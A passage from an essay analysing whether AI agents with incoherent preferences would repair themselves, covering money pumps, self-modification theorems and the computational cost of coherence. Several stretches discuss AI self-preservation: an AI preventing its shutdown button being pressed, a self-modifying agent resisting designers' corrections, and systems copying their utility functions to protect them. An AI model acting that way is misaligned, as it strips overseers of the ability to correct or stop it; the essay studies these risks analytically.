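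Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose the woman moves to Lisbon and her new employer goes bankrupt. She can now take the Leeds job without the bonus or be unemployed. Both are worse than the Leeds job with the bonus, so if she applied Thornley's rule literally, she could choose neither. If she uses history only to break ties, as Petersen intends, she takes the Leeds job without the bonus because she prefers it to unemployment.

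### Has the agent repaired itself without noticing?

An agent could formally keep its old preferences while the rule made it behave exactly as if it had new ones. That would in effect be repair, and Omohundro could argue that he was right.

The preferences themselves still can't be represented by a utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell explain why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant "equally good", anchovy would have the same utility as pepperoni and the same utility as mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utilities, but she prefers pepperoni.

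In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth argues that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He is especially concerned about Thornley's proposal for an AI that lets people switch it off. The AI would have no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, so it would not spend resources to bring about either outcome. Wentworth fears that it might adopt a plan in which nobody presses the button, then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen agrees that his rule alone would not prevent this, but says that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on the AI to do so.

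Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent does from what its preferences require. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its preferences equally allowed it to go to the water.

One way to test whether the rule changes an agent's preferences is to give two copies of the agent the same choice after different histories. Both choose between Lisbon and Leeds without the bonus, but only one has already turned down Leeds with the bonus. The rule requires that copy to choose Lisbon, while the other may choose either. If the agent had repaired its preferences by ranking the jobs, its history would make no difference. The same test works on a resolute agent with Allais preferences. After the draw succeeds, it keeps its 10/11 chance of $5 million,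 but if it were offered the same choice without the earlier draw, it would take the certain $1 million.

Small bonuses are another way to test for a gap in someone's preferences, because they don't decide the choice for a person who has one. If an economist sees the woman choose Lisbon and concludes that she is indifferent, he will wrongly predict that an extra £50 for Leeds would make her choose it every time. If he concludes that she prefers Lisbon, he will be wrong whenever she picks Leeds.

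The rule does sometimes settle a choice that the agent's preferences leave open, as it did for the copy that had to choose Lisbon. Petersen asks how many such gaps the rule could fill if the agent kept meeting choices it had not foreseen. He proves that the rule never fills a gap if the choices involve no new options. If new options appear, it may fill some gaps, but not all. Suppose the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. For the woman, these options would be the best Leeds job and the best Lisbon job. The proof doesn't cover unforeseen choices that also involve chance. For choices the agent does foresee, Petersen relies on an informal argument like the one about the mule.

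A defender of Omohundro could still describe the agent as an expected utility maximizer by changing what counts as an outcome. "Leeds without the bonus, after turning down Leeds with it" could be one outcome, and "Leeds without the bonus, as a first offer" another. This description always works if outcomes are whole histories, because we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent makes only choices that its rule allows, and 0 to every other history.

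But an agent that the trader has pumped until its money ran out is also an EU maximizer if we assign utility 1 to the history in which it pays for every swap and 0 to all others. Omohundro cannot have been predicting EU maximization in this sense, since an agent would not have to change anything to achieve it. His prediction requires an agent with a stable scale of value for outcomes such as jobs, money or won chess games, and an agent that follows a blocking rule may never have one.

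### What a money pump gives the agent reason to do

The fifth step of the inference from exploitability to repair was that no easier defence is good enough. For an agent with gaps but no cycles in its preferences, that step fails whenever the agent can remember what it turned down and foresee the offers it will get. It can then avoid every sure loss without acting against a preference, so a money pump gives it no reason to fill its gaps. It can permanently fall short of being an EU maximizer without losing anything as a result.

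An agent with three cyclic preferences can drop one for good, or keep all three and override one whenever a trader tries to exploit them. Overriding lets the agent still act on that preference the rest of the time. Tversky's student, for example, could go on ignoring small differences in intellectual ability among applicants, and abandon the habit only when it was about to cost him money.

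## Would the agent prefer its repaired self?

To repair a cycle, an agent has to give up at least one of its current preferences. It can judge whether that would be an improvement only by those preferences, including the one it would lose.

Omohundro made two predictions that are hard to reconcile. He thought a self-improving system would get rid of its circular preferences, but in the same San Francisco talk he said that if a system's utility function changed "in any way", the system would tend to behave in ways that were really bad from its current perspective. He expected the system to copy the function and lock the copies in safe places. In Memphis, he gave the example of an agent that loves books and acquires from a malicious arsonist the goal of burning them.

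Omohundro's reason for expecting a system to protect its utility function also applies to an agent with cyclic preferences, although he could reply that such an agent has no utility function to protect yet. If an agent's goals change, it will act against its present ones. An agent that now prefers C to A may, after a repair, choose A over C for the rest of its existence. The forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* suggests that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already rational to some degree. An agent with cyclic preferences may not be rational enough, because it would have to use those same preferences to choose a repair.

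### Three ways to repair a cycle

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can put the options in order by reversing any one of these preferences.

| Preference it reverses | New order | What it picks from all three |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

Suppose the agent expects to choose once from all three options after the repair, and judges each repair by the option it will get. It prefers A to B, so it prefers the repair that leads to A over the one that leads to B. Likewise, it prefers the B repair to the C repair, and the C repair to the A repair. Its preferences among the repairs form the same cycle it wanted to remove.

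Someone selling repairs could exploit this. Suppose the agent has downloaded a software patch that will make it pick A, but hasn't installed it. The seller offers to replace it with the C patch for 1 unit, then with the B patch for another unit, and then with the original A patch for a third. An agent without foresight accepts all three offers and pays 3 units for the patch it already had.

The seller has to do this before the agent installs anything. Once the agent ranks A first, it would not want to buy a patch that would make it pick C. Each repaired version would be content with its own repair, even though the unrepaired agent would have preferred one of the other patches. Its contentment is therefore no evidence that the agent chose well.

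The agent can do better if it expects to face its options two at a time. Each patch then makes it choose wrongly, by its present standards, on only one pair. Suppose it would pay £9 for A over B, £9 for B over C, but only £2 for C over A, and that each pair comes up equally often. The A patch costs it £2 whenever it chooses between A and C. Either of the other patches costs it £9 whenever the reversed pair comes up. Since sums of money can't form a cycle, the agent can rank the patches by how much they cost, and the A patch is best.

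The agent's preferences don require it to judge patches by pairs instead of by what it would pick from all three, though judging by pairs seems sensible. The two methods disagree. If the agent judges by what it would pick from all three, it would still prefer the C patch to the A patch.

### What the successor would do

Bales also points out that the repaired successor will spend resources on things the original agent doesn't want. Suppose Omohundro's driver, who prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, repairs himself by reversing that preference. His successor will pay for petrol and bridge tolls to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley. By the original driver's standards, this is worse than throwing the money away, because the trip takes him somewhere he likes less.

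The driver might accept the repair anyway, because one trip to Berkeley costs much less than circling the bay forever. An agent that rarely met a money pump might refuse it, because its successor's unwanted purchases could cost more than the pump would. Bales's argument assumes that the original agent cares about which outcome occurs, not only about what it gets itself. He also says it is unclear whether we should expect AIs to modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

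Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh warn that an expected utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for even a slight gain in what it includes. An agent that writes itself a utility function may therefore permanently lose some of its values, in ways it could not estimate beforehand.

An AI that looks after a garden might always have left a hole in the fence for hedgehogs, though nobody ever listed hedgehogs among its goals. If it writes itself a utility function that covers only flowers, vegetables and costs, the new version will block the hole to keep out rabbits and save a few lettuces. It will have no reason to reopen the hole, because its utility function gives hedgehogs no value. Armstrong and his co-authors think the danger of losing values in this way grows if later versions keep improving themselves, and is greatest for an agent that doesn't understand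 itself well. They add that an expected utility maximizer would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but that an agent that is not yet one has no reason to agree.

Omohundro saw part of this problem when he said in Memphis that programmers may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, and that the system will want to work out what they are before it changes anything. Careful thought might well save the hedgehogs. It would help less if the agent has cyclic preferences, because the agent can know exactly what it would lose with each repair and still not know which to choose.

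### Overruling a later self

Some agents would clearly welcome a repair. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an AI that values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of the same reward today. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units of reward that day and 30 on Wednesday.

| When it judges | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
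|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 | Wait for 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | Take 16 |

A trader could exploit this change of mind if the AI didn't foresee it. On Monday the AI would pay 1 unit to exchange a right to the 16 for a right to the 30, and on Tuesday it would pay half a unit to reverse the exchange.

An agent that discounted by the same percentage each day would not have this problem, because the relative weight of Tuesday and Wednesday would never change. Miller and Yampolskiy's AI can achieve something similar by rewriting its discount formula as

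1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the rewrite. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The 16 units are worth 16 ÷ 2 = 8 and the 30 are worth 30 ÷ 3 = 10, just as they were on Monday, so it waits.

This decision is easier than choosing among ways to repair a preference cycle. The AI's preferences on Monday satisfy all four axioms, and by those preferences the rewrite gets it something worth 10 instead of 8. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the AI cannot be content on Monday to let Tuesday's weights decide, because if it were, it would already have those weights.

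But the rewrite makes the AI's preferences depend permanently on the day it happened. If the AI had waited until Tuesday, it would have locked in a preference for the 16. The rewrite also makes the AI more and more patient. Before, it would wait an extra day for a reward only if waiting at least doubled it. A year after the rewrite, it would wait a day for an extra 0.3 per cent. The AI never decided that so much patience was good, but became this patient by continuing to apply the weights it gave to the distant future on the Monday of the rewrite.

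Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AI might leave its formula unchanged. Its creators may have prevented such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. They compare such an AI to a person who most wants to marry someone very charitable but dislikes being around people who put strangers before their families. She might not want to remove that dislike, because then she would no longer mind being neglected by someone she loved.

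The AI could also control its later self by leaving it with less intelligence or information, so that the later self would trust the earlier plan over its own judgement. The rewritten formula also depends on a reliable clock. A copy that travelled to another star at high speed would experience less time than one that stayed at home, so the two could have different preferences when they met again.

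### Filling the gaps

The woman choosing between Leeds and Lisbon can avoid sure losses by remembering what she has turned down, without forming a preference between the cities. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with preference gaps like hers would still gain by committing to fill them. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change to it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. If the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If the pair has anchovy and is offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. So the pair never gets from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although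 both John and David would rather have pepperoni than mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, they could make a deal and draw lots. With some probability, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. With some other probability, David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they will end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. With made-up chances for the final pizza, the result might look like this:

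| Final pizza | Chance without the deal | Chance with the deal | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 30% | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 40% | 40% | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 30% | 40% | 3 | 2 |

John's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and David's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to keep making commitments until a utility function describes its preferences.

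Thornley replied in the comments that John and David miss the pepperoni only because they refuse every swap that they don't both like immediately. If they could foresee the swap for pepperoni after the swap for anchovy, then under his own rule they would accept both swaps, and the deal would add nothing. If they couldn't, they would never know what they had missed, so missing it would give them no reason to change. He compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

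Wentworth and Lorell admit that it is odd for their pair to plan ahead when making the deal but not when trading. They suggest that the planning might come from a designer or from evolution instead. Thornley accepts that someone who planned ahead could improve an agent that didn't, but only if some offers were more likely than others.

Suppose the woman never looks ahead. There is a 50 per cent chance that choosing Lisbon would lead to a better offer from Leeds, and a 50 per cent chance that choosing Leeds would lead to a better offer from Lisbon. Whichever city she commits to, she misses the better offer half the time. If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, she would miss it 40 per cent of the time by always choosing Lisbon.

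Thornley's reply is convincing for an agent that plans its own trades. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still works for an AI that sends out copies of itself that need few resources and trade without planning. Such an AI might well fill the gaps in the copies' preferences and leave the gaps in its own. Even then, the deal between John and David requires them to expect the same offers. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both would accept.

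### Judging a rewrite by the right standard

An agent can also judge a change to itself in the wrong way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their utility function at any step. In the paper's example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug that lets it swap its utility function for one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

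| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Foresees how the swap will change its play | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Makes no difference | Makes the swap |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | Sees nothing to choose between swapping and not swapping |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | Refuses, because it would win fewer games |

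Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing as well as possible, every later version will choose equally well, as judged by the original utility function. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

Harmless here means harmless to the original goals. A realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines goals that would let an AI accept such corrections. It also includes a test for the opposite problem, an incentive for the AI to change its own goal. A goal fails the test if the AI's best action would change once the AI ignored any extra value it could gain from having a different goal. An AI whose goal passed would never repair itself for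 the benefits of the repair, so designers might be able to remove the incentive that Omohundro describes.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, which could judge each patch by its present preferences, predict the effects perfectly, and still rank the patches in a circle. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the world reacts the same way whatever utility function the agent has. Omohundro mentions an exception that he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals, who might then leave it alone. A visible repair might deter traders in the same way.

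*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if a realistic agent is slightly imperfect. In its model, the agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Looking ahead from any step, the agent can therefore expect at most 1/(1 − γ) units of discounted utility.

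They first consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent may accept a rewrite that causes the loss if this product is no more than ε. Its worst possible loss, looking ahead from step t, is therefore

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most it can hope for is 10, and the worst loss grows like this:

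| Step | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67, the agent could lose everything it still had to gain. A single rewrite would be enough if the harm came late.

Other imperfections don't grow this way. With the same γ, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 at any step, and one whose beliefs are wrong by up to 0.01 can lose at most about 1.65. An agent with the wrong discount rate doesn't get worse over time either. These agents do the best they can by their slightly mistaken standards, so they never install a version that is worse by those standards.

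Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do as badly as these worst cases. They also assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. This assumption may make repair look better than it is in one respect, because a rewrite can make correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes which improve an AI's performance now can weaken its ability to learn from feedback later. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was a poor optimizer would be more reluctant to modify itself. It would seem to have good reason to be, although its reasoning about the danger would also be imperfect.

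### Passing goals on to a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI would fear an improved version of itself for the same reason people fear advanced AI. The new version might have different goals and be better at achieving them.

An AI might hope to avoid this by training its successor on the same objective that its designers used. Salib replies that training may not have given the AI that objective. Suppose designers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into paper clips. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it uses up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

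Salib also cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

He considers three abilities that an AI might acquire: understanding the danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. He thinks they will most likely arrive in that order, so he predicts that AIs with roughly human abilities would prefer to pause their own improvement until they could make sure that a successor would share their goals.

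An AI could test each successor before handing over to it, but a test can fail. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the test as a program that must approve or reject every proposed replacement. It then constructs adversarial candidates, using the ability of programs to refer to their own code.

Salib writes about gains in ability, but a repair need not make an AI more capable. How far his argument applies to repair depends on how the AI stores its preferences. If it keeps them in an explicit list, it can reverse one entry and leave the rest alone. If they are spread across a neural network's billions of parameters, it may have to retrain itself to change one, and that could change many of its other preferences.

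### Which flaws would the agent want to repair?

An agent that always minimises the chance of the worst outcome violates continuity, but it can still rank any two versions of itself. Its repaired self, an expected-utility maximiser, would sometimes accept a slightly higher chance of the worst outcome in return for something else, and the agent considers every such trade a mistake. Since no trader can force a sure loss on it either, it has no reason to repair itself.

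Before the draw, the ticket holder with Allais preferences would like to become someone who will keep the risky ticket if the draw succeeds. But that does not mean she would like to become an EU maximizer. Leaving aside ties, an EU maximizer has to choose in one of two ways.

| | L1 or L2 | L3 or L4 |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket holder now | L1 | L4 |
| A cautious EU maximizer | L1 | L3 |
| A bold EU maximizer | L2 | L4 |

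Either successor would make one choice she thinks is wrong. A version of her that kept her present preferences and stuck to its plan for this draw would make both choices the way she wants, so she has more reason to become resolute than to repair her preferences.

An agent with cyclic preferences has a reason to prefer some repairs to being pumped. If it holds A and expects a trader to lead it round the cycle once, it expects to end up with A less 3 units. With the A patch it would keep A and pay nothing, which it prefers. It would like the C patch even better, because it would pay 1 unit for C and stop there. With the B patch it would end up with B at best, so if it would pay more than 3 units to have A instead of B, it would rather be pumped than have that repair. If it had held B when it first heard about the trader, it would have had the same reason to install the B patch as it now has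 to install the A patch.

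## Can a bounded agent make all its preferences coherent?

An agent with one cycle of three options has only six possible orders to choose from, but with thousands of options and many overlapping cycles, there are far more orders than it could ever compare. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computation, may therefore want to repair its preferences but be unable to work out how.

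### Fast problems and hard problems

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if it never needs more than kn^c steps for an input of size n, where k and c are fixed numbers. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would finish n² steps in 10 microseconds but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

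Sometimes a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time even though nobody knows how to find one that quickly. Suppose we ask whether an agent could remove all its cycles by dropping at most ten preferences. If it could, a list of those preferences would prove it, because anyone could delete them and check for cycles again. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, where a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, and the hardness results below depend on that conjecture or a similar one.

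### Breaking every cycle with the fewest changes

An agent can quickly find one cycle in a list of preferences using the depth-first search. Removing every cycle is also easy if the agent doesn't care what it ends up wanting. It could rank its options alphabetically, or become indifferent between all of them. It is hard to remove every cycle while keeping as many of its present preferences as possible.

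Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, B to D, and D to A. These preferences form two cycles, one through A, B and C and the other through A, B and D. If the agent repairs each cycle when it finds it, it might drop C over A and then D over A. But both cycles contain A over B, so dropping that one preference would have been enough. If a hundred cycles shared one preference, an agent that repaired them separately might drop a hundred preferences instead of one.

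Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem, and it is NP-hard. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second. A faster method finds the best order for every subset of the options, starting with the smallest subsets. That takes roughly 20 million steps for 20 options, but 100 options have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

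Dropping the fewest preferences may not be the best repair either. If the agent would pay £9 to keep A over B but only £2 to keep each of the others, it should instead drop C over A and D over A, for a total of £4. Economists use a similar measure for shoppers, the minimum cost index, which is based on the cheapest way to break every cycle in a record of purchases. Shiozawa's *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* proves that computing this index is NP-hard by showing that a fast method would also solve the feedback arc set problem.

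A nearly minimal repair is easier to find. If the agent has a preference between every two options, it can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of reversals in polynomial time, though the time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks. Simply ranking the options by how many others each one beats reverses at most five times as many preferences as necessary. If the agent has no preference between some pairs, the standard methods have weaker guarantees, which get worse as the number of options grows.

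The agent might instead disregard whole purchases as mistakes. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, shows that finding the largest consistent set of purchases is NP-hard. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, prove that no polynomial-time approximation can guarantee to keep any fixed fraction of that set, however small.

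Making the same allowance for every purchase is much easier. An economist might infer a preference only if the basket the shopper turned down cost less than, say, 90 per cent of what she spent. Afriat's index is the highest percentage at which her inconsistencies disappear. To find it, a program sorts the cost ratios for all pairs of purchases, then repeatedly tests the middle one and discards half of those left. For 1,000 purchases, it sorts about a million ratios but needs only about 20 tests. An agent can therefore measure its inconsistency quickly this way even when it can't find the best purchases to disregard.

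Some versions of the money pump index are also harder to compute than others. Echenique and colleagues wanted the average over all of a household's cycles. Their 26 shopping periods allow about 95,000 possible cycles of two, three or four periods, but about 4 × 10²⁵ of all lengths. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on that study, prove that computing the mean or median index is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Computing the largest or smallest value takes only polynomial time, because a program can find the worst cycle without listing the others. An agent worried about traders would probably want the largest value, since it is the biggest share of the agent's spending that a trader could take through any one cycle.

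### Preferences over combinations

These methods start from an explicit list of preferences, but few agents could write one out. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out that a shopper can form 1,024 bundles from ten goods. That makes 523,776 pairs of bundles to compare, and a typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 items.

An agent can save space by storing its preferences as rules about features. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, each rule states what the agent prefers for one feature, given the values of some others and with everything else equal. Suppose a diner likes wine that suits her food, so she prefers red with meat and white with fish. She also likes food that contrasts with her wine, so she prefers fish when the wine is red and meat when it is white. If she has meat and red wine, she would rather change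 the meat to fish. She would then rather change the red to white, the fish back to meat, and the white back to red, so her preferences over the four meals form a cycle.

With 40 features that each have two possible values, a few dozen rules can cover a trillion combinations. Judy Goldsmith, Jérôme Lang, Mirosław Truszczyński and Nic Wilson proved in 2008 that checking a CP-net for cycles is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder, because a cycle can be too long to write down. The agent can avoid this check by choosing rules in which no feature depends on itself, directly or through other features, since the network then has no cycles. The diner breaks this condition because her choices of food and wine depend on each other.

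Bales suggests that greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more distinctions between outcomes can form more preferences, and then has more to keep consistent.

### Beliefs about connected claims

To maximize expected utility, an agent also needs coherent probabilities. Suppose three judges will each vote guilty or not guilty, and the agent thinks that any two of them have an 80 per cent chance of voting differently. For each pair, a bookmaker sells the agent an 80p ticket that pays £1 if those two judges disagree. The three tickets cost £2.40. But with only two possible votes, at least two judges must agree, so at most two tickets can pay and the agent loses at least 40p.

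Any two of these probabilities are compatible, so the agent would not find the mistake by checking them in pairs. With n yes-or-no claims, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsehood. To be coherent, the agent's probabilities must all follow from a single way of spreading probability over those combinations. Dragonevskiy (2026) explains in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking whether one exists is NP-complete.

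### Does acting "as if" avoid the problem?

An agent can be an EU maximizer without calculating any utilities, so it might seem to avoid these difficulties. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defended rational models of human thought this way, pointing out that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that the problem is hard whatever method the agent uses. If an agent quickly made the choice with the highest expected utility in every situation, its behaviour would be a fast method for solving the problem, and no such method exists if the problem is NP-hard. Bossaerts and colleagues make the same argument against the view that people choose as if they had Savage's utilities and probabilities.

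Their example is a backpack that can hold a weight of 265. The owner has ten items, each with a value and a weight, and wants the most valuable load. If she packs the items with the most value per unit of weight first, she gets five items worth 322. The best load has three items, which together weigh 265 and are worth 375. She could find it by trying all 1,024 sets of items, but each extra item doubles the number of sets. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. An agent that always chose the best load quickly would have a fast solution to this problem, whether it used arithmetic, instinct or a neural network.

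Van Rooij and colleagues consider several ways the agent might avoid this problem. Choosing unconsciously would still require computation. Evolution could not have worked out every answer in advance, because people face an unlimited variety of new situations and no brain could store an answer to each. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* adds that relying on evolution to supply fast shortcuts moves the hard problem from the mind to evolution. An agent that uses a rule of thumb is not an EU maximizer in the cases where the rule gives a different answer, and for an NP-hard problem there are infinitely many such cases. A close approximation would be better, but for many problems, guaranteeing one is as hard as finding the exact answer.

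The solution they accept is to restrict the situations considered. An agent might choose exactly as an expected utility maximizer would in the situations it normally meets, and differently in others, just as birds can fly in ordinary winds but not in every storm.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, looks at how much an agent has to give up if it wants to maximize expected utility in polynomial time. He considers an agent making many risky choices together, such as an investor with dozens of assets. If she treats income from one asset as interchangeable with income from another, her utility function must have the form

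u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the income from asset i. She must therefore be able to decide on each asset separately. If she cares only about her total income, she must also be neutral towards risk, so that an even chance of £2 million is worth exactly as much to her as a certain £1 million. An agent with less symmetrical preferences has more freedom. It could decide how much sunscreen and how many winter coats it would buy in each possible city, and then choose a city.

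Camara then proves a result that is a bigger problem for Omohundro. For many goals, an agent that obeys the axioms and decides in polynomial time can't guarantee itself any fraction of the best possible payoff, however small. An agent that violates the axioms can also decide in polynomial time and guarantee itself a fraction such as a half or two-thirds. A bounded agent that has such a goal and wants a guarantee would therefore be worse off if it made all its choices fit the axioms.

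### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, which an agent may never meet. Bossaerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. About 77 per cent found the best load when they could do so by packing the items with the most value for their weight first, but only about 7 per cent found it in the hardest problems.

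A computer can often do much better. If the weights are whole numbers and the limit is 265, a program can solve a knapsack problem with 100 items by filling in a table of about 26,500 entries. If the limit is very large, a program can still get within 1 per cent of the best value in polynomial time.

Repairing preferences can also be easy if the agent only has to drop one or two of them. Suppose its record contains 5,000 choices. If dropping one preference is enough to break every cycle, the agent can find it by trying each in turn. If it has to drop two, there are about 12.5 million pairs to try, which is still manageable, but if it has to drop ten, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations.

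According to Bossaerts and colleagues, the hardest cases of several well-studied problems lie within a narrow range. They add that many of the real-life cases researchers have examined were hard, but that little is known about the cases people usually face. There is even less evidence about the preferences of a future AI. The complexity results rule out a method that quickly finds the best repair for every agent, but a particular agent might still find its own best repair quickly.

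Bales accepts that coherence takes computation but doesn't think this settles the question. An agent could describe the world more coarsely. If it reduced 40 two-valued features to ten, it would have 1,024 combinations to rank instead of about a trillion, but it would treat some outcomes as identical even if it had cared about the difference. It could also approximate expected utility maximization, or be coherent only in situations it is likely to meet or where others are likely to exploit it. An AI that dealt mainly with humans might need to remove only the flaws that humans could find. Bales adds that an agent could put the effort of becoming consistent into something else, such as understanding the stock market better.

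Camara's result makes the reply about approximation less reassuring. An agent can approximate the best payoff, or it can obey the axioms exactly with a simpler utility function, but for many goals it can't do both quickly. So an agent that counts as "approximately rational" because it gets good results may still have preferences that violate the axioms.

### Protection against limited traders

Traders have limited resources too, so an agent might aim to be safe only from traders it could actually meet. In the example of the judges, the bookmaker had to sell three tickets together to guarantee a profit. A bookmaker who could combine only two could not have done so.

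Dragonevskiy proves a general version of this, in which traders can combine bets on at most k claims, linked by one of a fixed list of logical rules. An agent is safe from all these traders if and only if its probabilities are coherent within every such group of claims. If its probabilities are incoherent, the theorem gives the size of the loss. The bookmaker makes at least 13p by selling the agent a third of a ticket on each pair of judges. That matches the smallest change that would make the agent coherent, lowering each probability by about 13 percentage points, from 80 to 67 per cent.

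For any fixed k, the agent can check all groups of k claims in polynomial time, though the work increases quickly with k. Among 1,000 claims, there are about 166 million groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Logical rules link the claims in only some of these groups, but an agent that doesn't know which ones may have to check them all. An agent that is coherent in groups of three may still lose money to a trader who can combine four claims.

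*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the traders' computing time instead. The paper's reasoner gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its probabilities as it proves more statements. Each probability is the price at which traders can buy or sell a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a theorem that, for any procedure that supplies the proofs, a computer program can meet this standard.

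A fully coherent agent would have to be certain of every digit of π, because logic determines them all. A logical inductor can learn to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10 per cent, then revise those probabilities when it has had time to calculate the digit.

The standard still allows a trader to make a large profit, as long as the profit has a limit. The theorem shows only that a program can compute suitable probabilities, and the computation might take a very long time. It also concerns beliefs rather than preferences, so it doesn't help a driver who keeps going round the bay because he prefers each city to the last. He could avoid unlimited losses just by capping what he spends on petrol, but a logical inductor can't limit its losses this way because it has to keep quoting prices and accepting trades.

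### Is it worth becoming a little more coherent?

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in 2017 that an agent that cannot be fully coherent can still benefit from becoming less incoherent. They showed that, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, certain ways of doing so always make the agent's beliefs more accurate.

The judges again provide an example. Their error is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

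| Probability that judges 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 disagree | Bookmaker's sure profit | Error if all three agree | Error if judge 2 is alone | Error if judge 1 or 3 is alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 40p | 1.92 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 73%, 73%, 73% | 20p | 1.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 67%, 67%, 67% | None | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80%, 80%, 40% | None | 1.44 | 0.24 | 1.04 |

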